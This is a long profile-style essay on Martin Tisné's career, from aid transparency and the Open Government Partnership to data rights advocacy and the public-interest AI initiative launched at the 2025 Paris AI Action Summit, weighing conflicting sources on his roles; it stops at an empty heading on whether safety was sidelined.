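# Martin Tisné: from aid transparency campaigns to public-interest AI

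## Career in outline, and the campaigns for open aid and open government

Martin Tisné has spent about twenty years setting up and funding organisations that press governments, and more recently technology companies, to be more open. He studied at Oxford and the London School of Economics, and started out in Rwanda with the United Nations and the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts. According to *Martin Tisné*, his speaker profile for the OKFestival conference, he saw first-hand there how governance and corruption could affect elections. Anti-corruption work led him to foreign aid, then to open government and philanthropy, and he has worked on artificial intelligence since 2023.

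His main posts, with dates as close as the records allow:

- By May 2007: director of the Network for Integrity in Reconstruction at Tiri, an anti-corruption group in London
- 2008: one of the founders of Publish What You Fund, a campaign for aid transparency
- By 2010, until about 2012: director of the Transparency and Accountability Initiative
- 2011 to 2016: civil society member of the Open Government Partnership's steering committee
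- 2012 to 2018: director of policy, then investment partner, at Omidyar Network
- From October 2018: managing director or vice president (profiles differ) at Luminate
- From November 2023: chief executive of AI Collaborative
- 2025: envoy for public-interest AI at the Paris AI Action Summit, and founder of Current AI, whose board he chairs

Most of the sources for this list are short profiles of the kind people supply to employers and event organisers. The Omidyar Network and Luminate dates come from The Org's *Martin Tisné*, an aggregated career page, and are best treated as approximate. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a research group that has published his essays, gives the dates for AI Collaborative and Current AI. Tisné lists the envoy post on his social media profile.

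The profiles sometimes disagree. Silicon Flatirons' *Martin Tisné* lists him as managing director of Luminate, while a nearly identical text from the Ada Lovelace Institute lists him as vice president. The OKFestival profile is on the website of a 2014 event but includes a job title that The Org dates to 2016, so somebody presumably updated it later. These differences matter little, but the profiles also use the word "founder" loosely, which matters more because much of Tisné's reputation depends on it.

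### Tiri and Integrity Watch Afghanistan

Tiri, renamed Integrity Action in 2012, is the earliest of his employers to be documented outside his own profiles. Open Society Foundations' *Stemming Corruption in Post-Conflict Reconstruction* (2007), the notice for a talk he gave in New York that May, lists him as director of Tiri's Network for Integrity in Reconstruction, which linked civil society groups from eight post-war countries. He presented case studies from places such as Afghanistan, Kosovo, Mozambique and Sierra Leone. His theme was that accountability, professionalism and control of corruption can make a return to conflict less likely. CSIS's *Integrity in Post-War Reconstruction* announces a second talk on the same research.

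Integrity Watch Afghanistan helped set up the network. *Community Monitoring for Postwar Transformation* (Beyerle 2016) describes its best-known programme. A village chose a building project that mattered to it and elected two volunteers to monitor the work. Integrity Watch trained the volunteers and obtained the blueprints and budgets. The volunteers visited the site every week and reported to their neighbours each Friday, often around prayers at the mosque. In the first campaign, in Jabulsaraj district, monitors found a contractor building a school with poor bricks, and villagers occupied the site until the company brought better ones.

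The programme grew from ten villages in 2007 to almost 400 local initiatives by 2013. Lorenzo Delesgues, who helped run it, estimated that community pressure solved the problem in about a third of cases. In another third the monitors found nothing wrong or the builders cooperated, and in the rest the effort failed. These figures come from an insider, but he would probably have claimed more success if he had been trying to impress people.

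Beyerle writes that Delesgues, his former classmate Yama Torabi and a young Afghan activist, Pajhwok Ghoori, founded the organisation together in October 2005. Beyerle does not name Tisné as a founder, but the chapter is about village monitoring and relies on interviews and correspondence with Delesgues, so this is only weak evidence that Tisné was not one.

Other records place Tisné's employer, Tiri, close to the founding of Integrity Watch Afghanistan. Integrity Action's *About us* lists the group among those it helped set up, and Beyerle credits Tiri and Norway's aid agency with early support, including the freedom to spend $30,000 on the monitoring pilot. Neither source mentions Tisné, but a supporting role is plausible because he was running Tiri's reconstruction network by 2007.

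The profiles have changed how they describe Tisné's role in the Afghan group. In 2012, Publish What You Fund's governance page, quoted in SourceWatch's *Martin Tisne*, described him as having "helped launch" it, and the OKFestival profile uses the same phrase. The Luminate profiles and Paris Peace Forum's *Martin Tisné*, from 2023, instead call him its co-founder. The outside evidence fits the older wording and doesn't rule out the newer one, but gives no particular reason to prefer it.

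### Publish What You Fund and the common format for aid data

Aid transparency means publishing how much donors spend on foreign aid, where and on what, in a form others can use. It became a cause after the Paris Declaration of 2005, in which donors accepted that aid works better when it follows the recipient country's own priorities, runs through that country's systems and is accountable to its people. A small group of reformers, mainly in Britain, recalled in the Center for Global Development's *Ten Years of Aid Transparency* (2018) that they saw none of this was possible unless people could see where the money went.

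Karin Christiansen, who led Publish What You Fund at its launch, told IRIN for *What Happens to Aid Money?* (2008) that Ugandan officials in 2006 knew of only about half the aid projects in their country. She said the rich countries' Development Assistance Committee collected good figures, but they were two years old when published, too late to help a ministry write next year's budget. Money also passed from donor to UN agency to international charity to local charity, which made it easy to count twice.

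Some reformers hoped that taxpayers would trust aid more if they could follow it. Others wanted to help poor countries' governments and parliaments plan, and others wanted to tackle waste and corruption. A report designed for one of these audiences would have failed the rest, and donors would have been able to choose which audience came first. The reformers settled on an open data standard, under which each donor publishes its figures once, in a common format, and anybody can use them for any purpose. They later acknowledged that they had aimed to "smuggle in transparency as a technical-sounding change" that would in time alter the balance of power in aid.

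At the aid effectiveness forum in Accra, Ghana, in September 2008, Britain's Department for International Development and thirteen other donors, including the World Bank and the European Commission, launched the International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI). They promised to develop the common format by the end of 2009. A group of non-profits that included Tiri, Access Info and ActionAid launched Publish What You Fund at the forum on 1 September. The campaign supported the donors' work from outside and pushed other donors to adopt the format. Christiansen also told IRIN that the campaign would in time rank donors by how much they disclosed.

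Progress was slow at first. The British department published the first data in the new format in February 2011, according to Publish What You Fund's *The Story of Aid Transparency*, and that October the campaign's pilot index found little information usable for making decisions or holding donors to account. The United States joined IATI at the end of 2011 but published nothing until early 2013. By the 2018 index, 93% of the 45 donors covered were publishing in the IATI format, and half published monthly, up from a quarter in 2016. More than 800 organisations had by then published data on over a million activities.

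Those numbers measure publication, and the campaign compiled the index itself. It is harder to show that the data was used. Bangladesh and Myanmar were importing IATI data into their own systems by 2016 but had to supplement it with locally gathered figures, and the 2018 retrospective concedes that published data has little value until donors, governments and civil society use it. The 2022 index warned that data quality had deteriorated since the previous edition. In March 2025 Publish What You Fund cancelled the 2026 index, with all later editions in doubt unless it could find more money, and warned that aid transparency might now decline unchecked. If that warning is right, the 93% reflected donors' wish to rank well as much as an established habit of openness.

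Accounts of who founded Publish What You Fund conflict more openly than those of Integrity Watch's founding. The 2018 retrospective, which the campaign first published, describes it as "founded by Martin Tisne" and says Christiansen arrived with fresh energy from earlier jobs in aid research and campaigning. But Devex's 2011 interview, *Karin Christiansen*, credits her with founding it in 2008, and IRIN was already calling her the founder in the month of the launch. The campaign's own timeline mentions only "a group of people".

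Tisné's time at Tiri probably explains the confusion over who founded the campaign. Integrity Action says the campaign began as one of its own programmes and became an independent organisation in 2011. Tisné was at Tiri in 2007. He may well have started the project in-house, with Christiansen leading it publicly from its launch, in which case both have a fair claim to have founded it. The 2012 governance page called him "one of the founders", the description that fits the other evidence.

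### How the Open Government Partnership began

By 2010 Tisné was working for the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, a donor collaborative (a body through which several foundations or governments pool money or agree on what to fund). Its members were large funders of open government, the practice of publishing official information, involving citizens in decisions and answering for results. The initiative continued after he left, and Publish What You Fund's *Introducing our new trustees* (2023) puts its members' active grants at over $500 million.

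Nathaniel Heller of Global Integrity, a transparency group with offices in Washington, wrote the most useful account of what happened next, partly because he wrote it before the partnership's launch, when there was less credit to claim. Heller traces the idea to conversations in the summer of 2010 among a few NGOs, a few donors (many of them involved in Tisné's collaborative) and two officials at the US National Security Council, Samantha Power and Jeremy Weinstein. They had in mind a small meeting where people working on open government could compare notes, not an international body.

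In September 2010 President Obama told the UN General Assembly that governments should return a year later with specific commitments to promote transparency, involve citizens, fight corruption and use new technology. The White House asked the collaborative for help. Tisné's first task, as he tells it in Open Government Partnership's *The Magic in the Room*, was to list the countries with an ambitious record on open government and find reformers inside each government and activists outside it. He did this by email and phone within a few weeks, and the list led to a meeting in Washington the following January, attended by equal numbers of officials and civil society representatives.

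That meeting opened on 21 January 2011 and lasted a day and a half. Open Government Partnership's *Transforming Multilateralism*, by a White House staff member who attended, describes how participants spent the first few hours telling stories. Brazil's comptroller general talked about random public audits of town spending. An Indonesian official explained how an online dashboard let people trace tsunami aid to individual houses, and an Indian activist showed pictures of village murals that listed who was receiving government benefits.

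The participants then argued over three design questions. One was whether to admit every country. They decided against it, and the founders later agreed on a test based on outside indicators of budget transparency, access to information, financial disclosure and citizen engagement, which 79 countries passed. Another was whether all members should make the same promises. They decided that each government would write its own national action plan after consulting the public. The hardest question was how to make members keep their promises. Nobody wanted another treaty, since existing treaties on corruption hadn't secured compliance by themselves, so the group settled on an independent body that would review each country's progress and report publicly every year.

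The United States, Britain and six other governments (South Africa, Norway, Indonesia, the Philippines, Brazil and Mexico) launched the partnership in September 2011, together with nine civil society organisations. Another 38 countries presented commitments in Brasília the next year. The steering committee's members had selected themselves from those who were interested and willing, and Heller had heard people involved from the start call this the partnership's "original sin".

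Heller never mentions Tisné by name, but the collaborative Tisné directed appears at every stage of Heller's account: in the first conversations, in the approach to practitioners that autumn, and in January 2011, when it offered to support a first member of staff, Julie McCarthy. In Heller's view, the partnership only took shape once she arrived. According to the Open Government Partnership's own profile, *Martin Tisné*, he incubated the partnership as the collaborative's director, helped to found it, and then served on the steering committee until 2016. Heller's account is consistent with this.

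The Luminate profiles go further, saying that Tisné founded the partnership "alongside the Obama White House". This is hard to reconcile with Heller's version, in which a group had the idea, or with Tisné's own essay, in which the White House made the approach and he went to the January meeting expecting an exchange of ideas. It is accurate to say that he "helped found" the partnership, and his work in those months was substantial.

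### Carrots without sticks

Piotrowski, Berliner and Ingrams (2022) recall in *The power of partnership in open government* that many people feared from the beginning that the partnership would be toothless. Governments choose their own commitments, and the main penalty for ignoring them is a critical report. In his essay, Tisné relayed the complaint that the process was "light on sticks, and heavy on carrots", called this a critical debate, and admitted that he and his colleagues didn't understand as well as they should why countries joined.

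Power, by then US ambassador to the UN, was blunter at the partnership's Paris summit five years after the launch. According to the text held by the Archives of Women's Political Communication, she told delegates that governments had left a significant proportion of their 3,000 pledges unfulfilled. She thought it was worse that so many of the pledges they had kept made little difference to anyone's life, since a right-to-information law, for example, doesn't help people who don't know how to use it.

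The best evidence on the other side is the book by Piotrowski and colleagues, who combined documents, interviews, process tracing and statistical analysis. They judge the partnership a success, but mainly for its indirect effects. They argue that it spreads norms and model policies, shifts resources towards reformers and brings together coalitions that can outlast a particular plan, so looking only at whether a government carried out the pledges in its plan understates the partnership's influence. Ingrams, Piotrowski and Berliner (2024) argue along similar lines in *Transnational approaches to improving public services*. This is a reasonable account of how a voluntary body could matter, but it is difficult to refute, since almost any later reform in a member country might count as an indirect effect.

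The Open Government Partnership's *OGP Annual Report* (2026) found that 86% of member countries implemented commitments in 2025, though this figure doesn't show how much of its plan each country carried out. On the global average, only 18% of commitments are rated highly ambitious, meaning that they stretch a government beyond what it already does. The strongest case is Nigeria, where the report credits more open procurement with saving about $155 million in the first half of 2025, and a public register of company owners with helping enforcement agencies recover over $105 million in 2024. Sums this large point to substantive reforms, though Nigeria might have made some of them without the partnership.

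In January 2026 the United States, which had convened the Open Government Partnership, withdrew from it with immediate effect. In the withdrawal letter, the General Services Administration (2026), the agency responsible for US participation, called the partnership "demonstrably ineffective", accused it of pushing divisive ideological agendas, and objected to any outside body passing judgment on an elected American government. The partnership pointed out in reply that membership creates no legal obligations and that members decide on their own reforms.

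American campaigners had the opposite complaint, that the United States was rolling back its existing commitments. In March 2025, eleven civil society groups asked the partnership to place the country under review, and to suspend it if it would not work with civil society, according to America Labs' *Statement on US Government Quitting Open Gov't Partnership* (2026). A second letter followed in July. Nextgov's *US withdraws from the Open Government Partnership* (2026) reported that the agency also dissolved the committee responsible for carrying out the American commitments that year. The United States later withdrew voluntarily.

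The Open Government Partnership's only sanction is to make members inactive or suspend them, and it has used this on smaller countries. It made Azerbaijan inactive in the partnership's first years, and in April 2026 it announced the permanent suspension of Georgia. Israel has also withdrawn. But Thailand joined in January 2026, and Benin, the Maldives, Timor-Leste and Zambia joined in the two years before that. When the United States left, the partnership still had more than 70 countries and 150 local governments, compared with 78 and 20 in 2019.

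## From open data to data rights at Omidyar Network and Luminate

In 2012 Tisné, who had been coordinating donors, joined Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up in 2004. It gives grants to non-profits and invests in companies whose work it considers socially useful. Tisné probably went from director of policy to investment partner in 2016, the date listed on The Org, since he signed a mailing-list post as policy director in May 2014 and still had that title in a Devex article in November 2015.

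The firm put a lot of its money into open data, which anyone can freely use, reuse and share. When the Open Data Institute opened in London to promote the use of open data, Omidyar Network contributed $750,000 alongside £10 million from the British government. Tisné told Millman, in *Open Data Institute opens with $750,000 funding from eBay founder*, that the institute would help shape an "open-data culture". Perini and Jarvis, in *Donors and investors* (2019), mapped 55 donors to open data and found Omidyar Network among the four with the most connections across the field. Their map counts links between donors and communities, not how much each donor spent.

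### The open data charters

By 2015 development agencies were talking about a "data revolution" to measure progress towards the UN's new Sustainable Development Goals. In *The 'data revolution' will be open* (2015), Tisné accepted that officials needed better figures on schools and disease, but complained that nobody had explained why the public should have them too. He thought governments would avoid the difficult decisions about releasing data until somebody made that case. A year earlier, in *The Ambition of Open Government Partnership*, he had argued for openness on commercial grounds: pension funds and sovereign wealth funds ought to want data on how open governments are, because it would help them judge risk.

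His profiles credit him with initiating the G8 Open Data Charter and the International Open Data Charter. G8 leaders signed the first on 18 June 2013, according to Open Data Charter (2016), committing themselves to five principles. The best known is that government data should be open by default. The Conversation's *Can the G8 Open Data Charter deliver real transparency* said that Britain, the summit's host, presented itself as a world leader on the subject. The claim that Tisné initiated this charter rests on his own profiles. He may well have lobbied for it, since advocacy was his job, but it's hard to see how one person at a foundation could have initiated an agreement between eight governments.

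The second charter is better documented. Web Foundation's *Toward an International Open Data Charter* (2015) says that a working group of the Open Government Partnership, co-chaired by the Canadian government and the foundation, wrote the draft. Omidyar Network was one of four bodies that convened the meeting to plan the public consultation. datos.gob.es' *International Open Data Charter* (2016), a Spanish government account, names six leaders of the effort: Omidyar Network, the Web Foundation, Canada's International Development Research Centre, and the governments of Canada, Mexico and the UK. Perini and Jarvis add that Omidyar Network backed establishing the charter as an organisation.

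Open Data Charter's *Who We Are* lists Tisné as a former board member and does not name a founder. He evidently represented his firm in a joint project, so The Org's "co-founded" fits better than "initiated".

The consultation drew over 350 comments, and the final text added a commitment to protect citizens' privacy and their say in how it is managed. So the open data movement had already noticed the problem Tisné would turn to next.

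### Luminate and the turn to data rights

Stephen King, who became Luminate's chief executive, told the philanthropy magazine Alliance in 2019 that around the time of the Arab Spring, he and his colleagues had expected technology to be a liberalising force and open data to be the future. He said the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's election and the rise of authoritarian governments challenged that assumption in 2016.

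Omidyar Network's governance programme became a separate organisation, Luminate, in late 2018. By then it had put about $320 million into 240 groups in 18 countries, according to Government Technology's *New Global Civic Tech Group Emerges from Omidyar Network*. King gave slightly lower figures and expected Luminate to provide around $60 million in 2019. He wanted the new organisation to campaign more openly itself as well as fund others. Tisné led its policy and advocacy, and its work on data and digital rights, which was one of four programmes.

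Tisné first worked on AI during this period. In 2017 Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation and LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman started the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund to pay for research on AI in the public interest. Luminate records that Tisné spoke for the fund on television, but this doesn't establish how much he shaped it. In May 2019 he joined the UK AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the British government.

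### Why consent is not enough

Tisné argued for data rights in three publications. These rights are legal claims that people have, individually or as groups, over how data about them is collected and used. *It's time for a Bill of Data Rights* appeared in MIT Technology Review on 14 December 2018. Stanford's Cyber Policy Center published the longest version of the argument, *The Data Delusion*, in July 2020. *Collective data rights can stop big tech from obliterating privacy* appeared in MIT Technology Review in May 2021.

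The 2018 essay opposed the popular idea that people should own their data and be able to sell it. Tisné argued that data about one person is worth little until a company combines it with data about thousands of others and sorts everybody into types, such as "heavy smoker with a drink habit". If the sorting is unfair, owning your own records doesn't make it fair. Keeping them private doesn't help much either, because a company can infer things about you from what it knows about other people. He instead proposed rights against unreasonable surveillance, hidden manipulation of behaviour, and unfair discrimination on the basis of data.

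The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ownership or rights* (2020) describes a 2020 panel at which Brittany Kaiser of the Own Your Data Foundation defended data ownership on financial grounds. She cited a figure of $17 a quarter for each person's Facebook data and said this would matter to the two billion people living on less than $2 a day. Tisné answered that payment would create powerful interests in collecting more data, and that the people whose data is worth least are the most likely to suffer from its use.

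*The Data Delusion* makes the general argument that data about some people allows inferences about others, so one person's refusal of consent can't prevent harm to the group that an algorithm puts her in. But the law mostly acts only after an individual shows that someone misused her data. By Tisné's figures, Facebook earned about $10 per user in 2018 and $22 billion in total, so the data is valuable in aggregate, but each person's provable loss is tiny. He concludes that protection has to be collective as well as individual.

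Tisné's 2021 essay uses the example of Google's purchase of Fitbit, which makes wearable fitness trackers. Google promised not to share wearers' health data with advertisers. According to a summary of the essay in Becker's Hospital Review, *Big Tech is trespassing on privacy*, Tisné thought the promise was a distraction because Google could still pool the records of wearers who hadn't opted out and learn to predict people's health from them.

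Suppose a woman has never worn a fitness tracker. From millions of people who have, a company learns that those her age who keep certain hours and have stopped going to the gym tend to develop heart trouble. It knows her age and habits from her phone, so it puts her in a high-risk group and shows her worse insurance offers. She never gave it any health data, and she can't withdraw the data that revealed the pattern, because it belongs to other people. Individual rights still give her some protection, since the company needed a few facts about her, but they protect her much less than they seem to.

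*The Data Delusion* distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm comes from data about the person harmed, as when an employer rejects somebody for her age. Inferred harm falls on people other than those who supplied the data. For example, researchers used public photos from a dating website to develop software that guesses sexuality from faces, which puts at risk the people it is later used on. Optimised harm comes from what a system is built to maximise, as when a video site steers viewers towards increasingly extreme material.

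Tisné compares data to carbon dioxide because other people's data, like their emissions, affects each of us more than our own does. Boing Boing (2018) reprinted an early version of the comparison with approval. The comparison works well as an argument against relying on consent, but less well as a guide to policy. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while the effect of data depends on how it is used. The same health records can help a hospital find a treatment or help an insurer avoid sick customers. Tisné's proposals allow for this difference, since he wants to regulate automated decisions more than data collection. He later called for investment in data sharing, which doesn't fit the comparison with a pollutant.

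The remedy is a Public Interest Data Bill. Companies and governments would have to disclose the data and source code behind high-risk algorithms and, before using the algorithms, publish assessments of their effects on groups. The public would have a real say in whether to use such systems, and regulators would have the money and powers to punish offenders. Most of this is ordinary regulation that could work without anyone settling what it means for a group to hold a right.

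### Objections

In *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse*, Lubin (2023) asks who gets to define the group. Unlike a universal right, a group right requires someone to decide who belongs, and whoever decides can leave people out. Governments are well placed to exclude people this way. Lubin cites China, which invokes sovereignty, a collective claim, while it tracks Uyghurs and collects their DNA, and Russia, whose forces rerouted the internet in occupied Kherson through Russian networks. He fears that collective data rights would give such governments respectable language for what they do. He still wants these rights to supplement individual ones.

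Tisné had already taken that position in 2020, when he called for both kinds of right, modelled on discrimination law. His bill also does not give any government or community control over its members' data, so Lubin's worst cases are stronger objections to other proposals, such as those based on national self-determination. China and Russia did these things without relying on collective data rights.

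Tisné told Schaake, in *Q&A*, that algorithms may sort people by seemingly random traits, such as wearing blue shirts and getting up early on Saturdays. The members of such a group don't know it exists and nobody represents them, so it is unclear who would speak for them if a regulator asked for the public's views. *Data protection beyond data rights* (2023) examines four kinds of intermediary that might act for people: data trusts, cooperatives, unions and decentralised autonomous organisations. These probably suit people who already know what they have in common, such as drivers for the same app. Salomé Viljoen, in Phenomenal World (2020), preferred to treat data governance as democratic representation, which would presumably leave more of the work to public institutions.

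In *A new balance for data protection*, the Brazilian researchers Valente and Brito Cruz broadly welcomed Tisné's paper but worried that the phrase "public interest" is so open that officials could use it to justify a great deal, especially where business interests have captured the government. They asked which values the bill would be based on, a question Tisné's three procedural requirements don't answer. Luminate itself published their criticism in a series of Latin American responses.

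Proving harm is also difficult. Tisné worried in 2020 that cases such as Lloyd v Google, over the collection of data from iPhones, would fail because they depended on individuals' experiences. The UK Supreme Court rejected the Lloyd claim in November 2021, largely because it included no proof of what each person had suffered.

Tisné's 2021 essay proposed two solutions. The first was group lawsuits, which the European Parliament had voted to require every member state to allow. The second was to copy a 2016 French law that lets advocacy groups demand the source code of a public-sector algorithm without first finding a "perfect plaintiff" who can prove harm. Group lawsuits work well for small losses repeated many times, but would do less about diffuse harms such as political polarisation. The French law makes it easier to find evidence, but it doesn't apply to companies, and source code alone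 doesn't show who was hurt.

Tisné agrees that existing law deals well with purely individual harms. But he objects that the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, has rules on automated decisions that apply only when the decision is fully automated, uses personal data and has significant effects. He also reports that half of Europe's data protection regulators had five or fewer technical experts, which suggests that weak enforcement is part of the problem and could affect a new bill too. Valente and Brito Cruz quote a colleague's view that Brazil's system of collective legal protection is more advanced than Europe's, but its data protection is less advanced.

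In *Fear of Data*, Ben-Shahar agrees that privacy laws do nothing about the serious social problems that data causes, but argues that they also stifle useful technology. Tisné's bill would be open to the same criticism if regulators defined "high-risk" too broadly.

### Funder and campaigner

Throughout these years Tisné helped to fund organisations that he had helped to start or run. He sat on the Open Government Partnership's steering committee while working for one of its funders. In a 2014 post written "from a funder's perspective", he called the partnership "one of the best returns on investment we've had", because its independent reviewers had given stars to 194 government commitments for being ambitious, relevant and mostly or fully complete. The reviewers awarded the stars, but the claim about value for money was Tisné's own, made as both a funder and an overseer of the partnership.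 It also assumed that governments wouldn't have made these reforms anyway.

The evidence for a grant to Publish What You Fund is thinner. The only source for the amount is Civic Tech Field Guide's *Publish What You Fund*, which lists $330,000 from Luminate in January 2015, more than three years before Luminate existed. Omidyar Network probably made the grant and the directory used the later name, since Luminate's *Alumni* page presents the older programme's grants as Luminate's own.

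The Open Data Institute is the best documented case. *Martin Adam Elysee TISNE*, an entry in Britain's company register at Companies House, lists him as a director of the institute from April 2015 to March 2022. He had earlier spoken for Omidyar Network when it funded the institute's launch. Foundations often put staff on the boards of groups they support, partly to monitor how their money is spent, and nothing in these records suggests that Tisné gained personally. The concern is more that a small field came to depend on a few people who were simultaneously its funders, board members and advocates, which would make it awkward for grantees to tell them that an idea wasn't working. Perini and Jarvis, who worked for a funder and a donor collaborative, acknowledge that donors' priorities had skewed the open data field.

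None of the profiles or announcements mentions whether Tisné stepped aside when his employer considered funding these groups. Luminate did describe one safeguard, disclosure. King told Alliance that it reported every grant in the IATI format that Publish What You Fund had promoted. These reports let outsiders see who received money, but not who argued for a grant or whether that person also sat on the recipient's board.

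## AI Collaborative, the Paris summit post and the idea of public-interest AI

In November 2023 Tisné moved from Luminate to AI Collaborative as chief executive. The Omidyar Group, the umbrella for Pierre and Pam Omidyar's philanthropy, lists AI Collaborative among its initiatives. AI Collaborative's stated purpose is to help regulate AI "based on democratic values and principles" and to give the public a voice in how that is done. In practice this presumably means arguing for rules and funding work that supports them, since a philanthropic body can't regulate AI itself.

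It is unclear how much money AI Collaborative has. InfluenceWatch's *AI Collaborative*, a critical profile on a conservative website, credits it with a $30 million endowment from Omidyar Network and lists Humane Intelligence, AI Now and an American trade union institute among its partners. But the source for both claims, a press release from Omidyar Network (2023), announces that firm's own funding for generative AI and mentions neither AI Collaborative nor Tisné. InfluenceWatch seems to have confused two Omidyar projects that began within weeks of each other. AI Collaborative's support for Current AI, the $400 million partnership that Tisné launched in Paris, is better documented. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest* (2025) lists it as one of seven core partners but does not state how much each gave.

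Tisné also sits on the board of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit through which companies and civil society groups work on responsible AI. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists him alongside people from Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Ford Foundation. According to his Paris Peace Forum profile, he had the seat by 2023 and has advised several heads of state on AI policy, though the profile doesn't name them. His board seat meant that he already had working relations with some of the firms whose dominance he would soon criticise.

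### The post in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It followed summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive with a doctorate in AI, led the preparations as President Macron's special envoy. Five thematic envoys worked with her: Tisné on public-interest AI, Sana de Courcelles on the future of work, Guillaume Poupard on trust, Roxanne Varza on innovation and culture, and Henri Verdier on global governance.

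Tisné's title in the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* is "Summit Envoy for Public Interest AI". A handbook by AFNU (2025), France's United Nations association, gives the French version, *envoyé du Sommet pour l'IA d'intérêt général*. Some coverage gave him a grander title. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation to support public*, called him France's "special envoy" for public-interest AI, which makes his job sound like Bouverot's. Computer Says Maybe, a technology podcast that interviewed him just before the summit, used both versions and said he was in charge of everything the summit was to deliver on public-interest AI.

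The press kit doesn't give the date or terms of his appointment, including whether he was paid. Bouverot's post was unpaid, so his may have been too. He was probably at work by June 2024, when his contact group started meeting. His Bluesky profile still described him as a thematic envoy at least five months after the summit, but his biography at the Groupe d'études géopolitiques omits the title. The profile was probably out of date, since a summit envoy has no obvious duties once the summit is over.

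His main task was to prepare a large international initiative for launch at the summit. According to the summit's press kit, the contact group had more than 200 members and had by then met three times. The organisers also consulted dozens of governments and hundreds of companies and civil society organisations. Separately, the Paris Peace Forum ran a call for projects and selected about 50 from around the world. Tisné had recruited people for the Open Government Partnership in a similar way in 2010. Three meetings of such a large group left little time for each member to speak, and it is unclear from these figures whether the people consulted changed the plan.

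### What the summit meant by public-interest AI

The summit's documents describe public-interest AI at length but never define it in a single sentence. Taken together, they suggest it means AI built and governed mainly for social benefit, with data, models and tools that many countries and organisations can reuse, and with citizens involved in the decisions. Straight after the summit, Computer Says Maybe recorded a live discussion of what people might have meant by the phrase they kept repeating.

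The press kit is clearer about the problems that public-interest AI was meant to solve:

- Inequality is growing between those who control AI and those who only use it.
- A small circle of private companies makes most of the progress, which leaves many countries with no leverage over a critical technology.
- Society is missing chances to solve problems such as cancer, because data is scarce and the projects that might use it are scattered.

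In response, France proposed a global platform that would act as an incubator. It would develop shared datasets, open models and methods of citizen participation for any government or organisation to reuse.

This answer best fits the problem of scarce data. Bouverot's favourite example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It was only possible because biologists had spent decades depositing their findings in a public database, and she wanted more databases like it. But the example is less encouraging about concentration, because DeepMind, which made such good use of the public data, belonged to one of the world's largest technology companies.

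Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck for public goods in AI is data, not computing power. Much of the data that could help cure cancer or analyse government policy isn't on the internet. Governments hold some of it in forms the public can't easily use, and could create more, provided they protect people's privacy. He also wanted to support smaller models designed for particular tasks.

That same month, however, Benoît Tabaka of Google France told French deputies that a company developing AI models has to raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros, largely to pay for computing, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). Both men could be right, because they had different models in mind. A group of hospitals with good scans might train a useful diagnostic tool fairly cheaply. But a programme of small, specialised models would do little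 to reduce concentration among big general-purpose models, where it is most severe.

The platform was also a change of approach for Tisné. His data rights proposals would have restricted what companies do with data, whereas public-interest AI is mostly an attempt to build alternatives to their products. Current AI's plans to fund audits, transparency and public engagement retain some of the earlier approach.

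### Neighbouring ideas, and a hard case

AI safety is the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of human control. It differs from public-interest AI, since a company could build a safe model that benefits only its shareholders, and a charity could build a well-meant medical model that gives dangerous advice. The organisers connected the two in the press kit, where they described safety and security as central to trust, and trust as a prerequisite for public-interest AI.

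Open-source AI is defined by what a developer releases and on what terms, whatever the motive. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry who was speaking for himself, told the Assemblée nationale that open source can serve political or strategic ends. He was discussing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he didn't consider fully open source because it had not published all its data. The summit's plan allowed for "controlled access" to some resources. That makes sense for resources such as patient records, which could benefit the public without being available for anyone to download.

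Public-interest AI isn't defined by state ownership either. A government can own a system that spies on its citizens, and the organisers wanted both public and private money to fund the platform.

Suppose a large technology company pays for an open model that finds breast cancer in scans, and any hospital can download and adapt it for free. The model would benefit patients, and the company's funding can't disqualify it as public-interest AI, at least by the summit's standards, since Google and Salesforce are core partners of Current AI. The difficulty is who controls the model. Tisné wrote in his statement for the press kit that decisions about AI are collective choices and that "society must remain in control". Here the company alone may have decided whose scans to use. If it left out women from some countries, the model might miss their tumours, and doctors there would struggle to find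 out why without details of the training data. The company could also stop updating the model once hospitals depend on it.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that when companies try to align AI with the public interest, the public must be able to contest what they do. This seems the right test for the cancer model. It would pass if outside researchers could audit it, patients and doctors could challenge how it was built and used, and hospitals could maintain their own version. Otherwise it would be a useful gift, but the company alone would still be deciding what the public interest is. The summit's documents set no such conditions, so the company could call the model "public-interest AI" either way. Valente and Brito Cruz's complaint about the phrase "public interest" in Tisné's data bill applies here too.

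### The summit statement

The participating governments issued a declaration on sustainable and inclusive AI for people and the planet on 11 February, according to the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025). The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 signatories. China and India signed. Chatham House's *Independent Thinking* (2025) noted that week that the United States and the United Kingdom had refused.

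The signatories affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- sustainability
- international cooperation

They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and set up an independent scientific panel, but both were already in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had adopted the year before. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

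Tisné's project, a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", is the first practical measure listed in the statement. It is meant to support work on data, models, audits, computing power and skills, and to make existing projects less fragmented. But only its "founding members" launched it, so signing the statement didn't oblige a country to contribute. The statement sets no sums of money, deadlines or penalties, so it is weaker than even the Open Government Partnership, which at least reviews its members' progress. The American refusal to sign matters most for the priority on market concentration, because most of the dominant companies are American.

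### Was safety sidelined?

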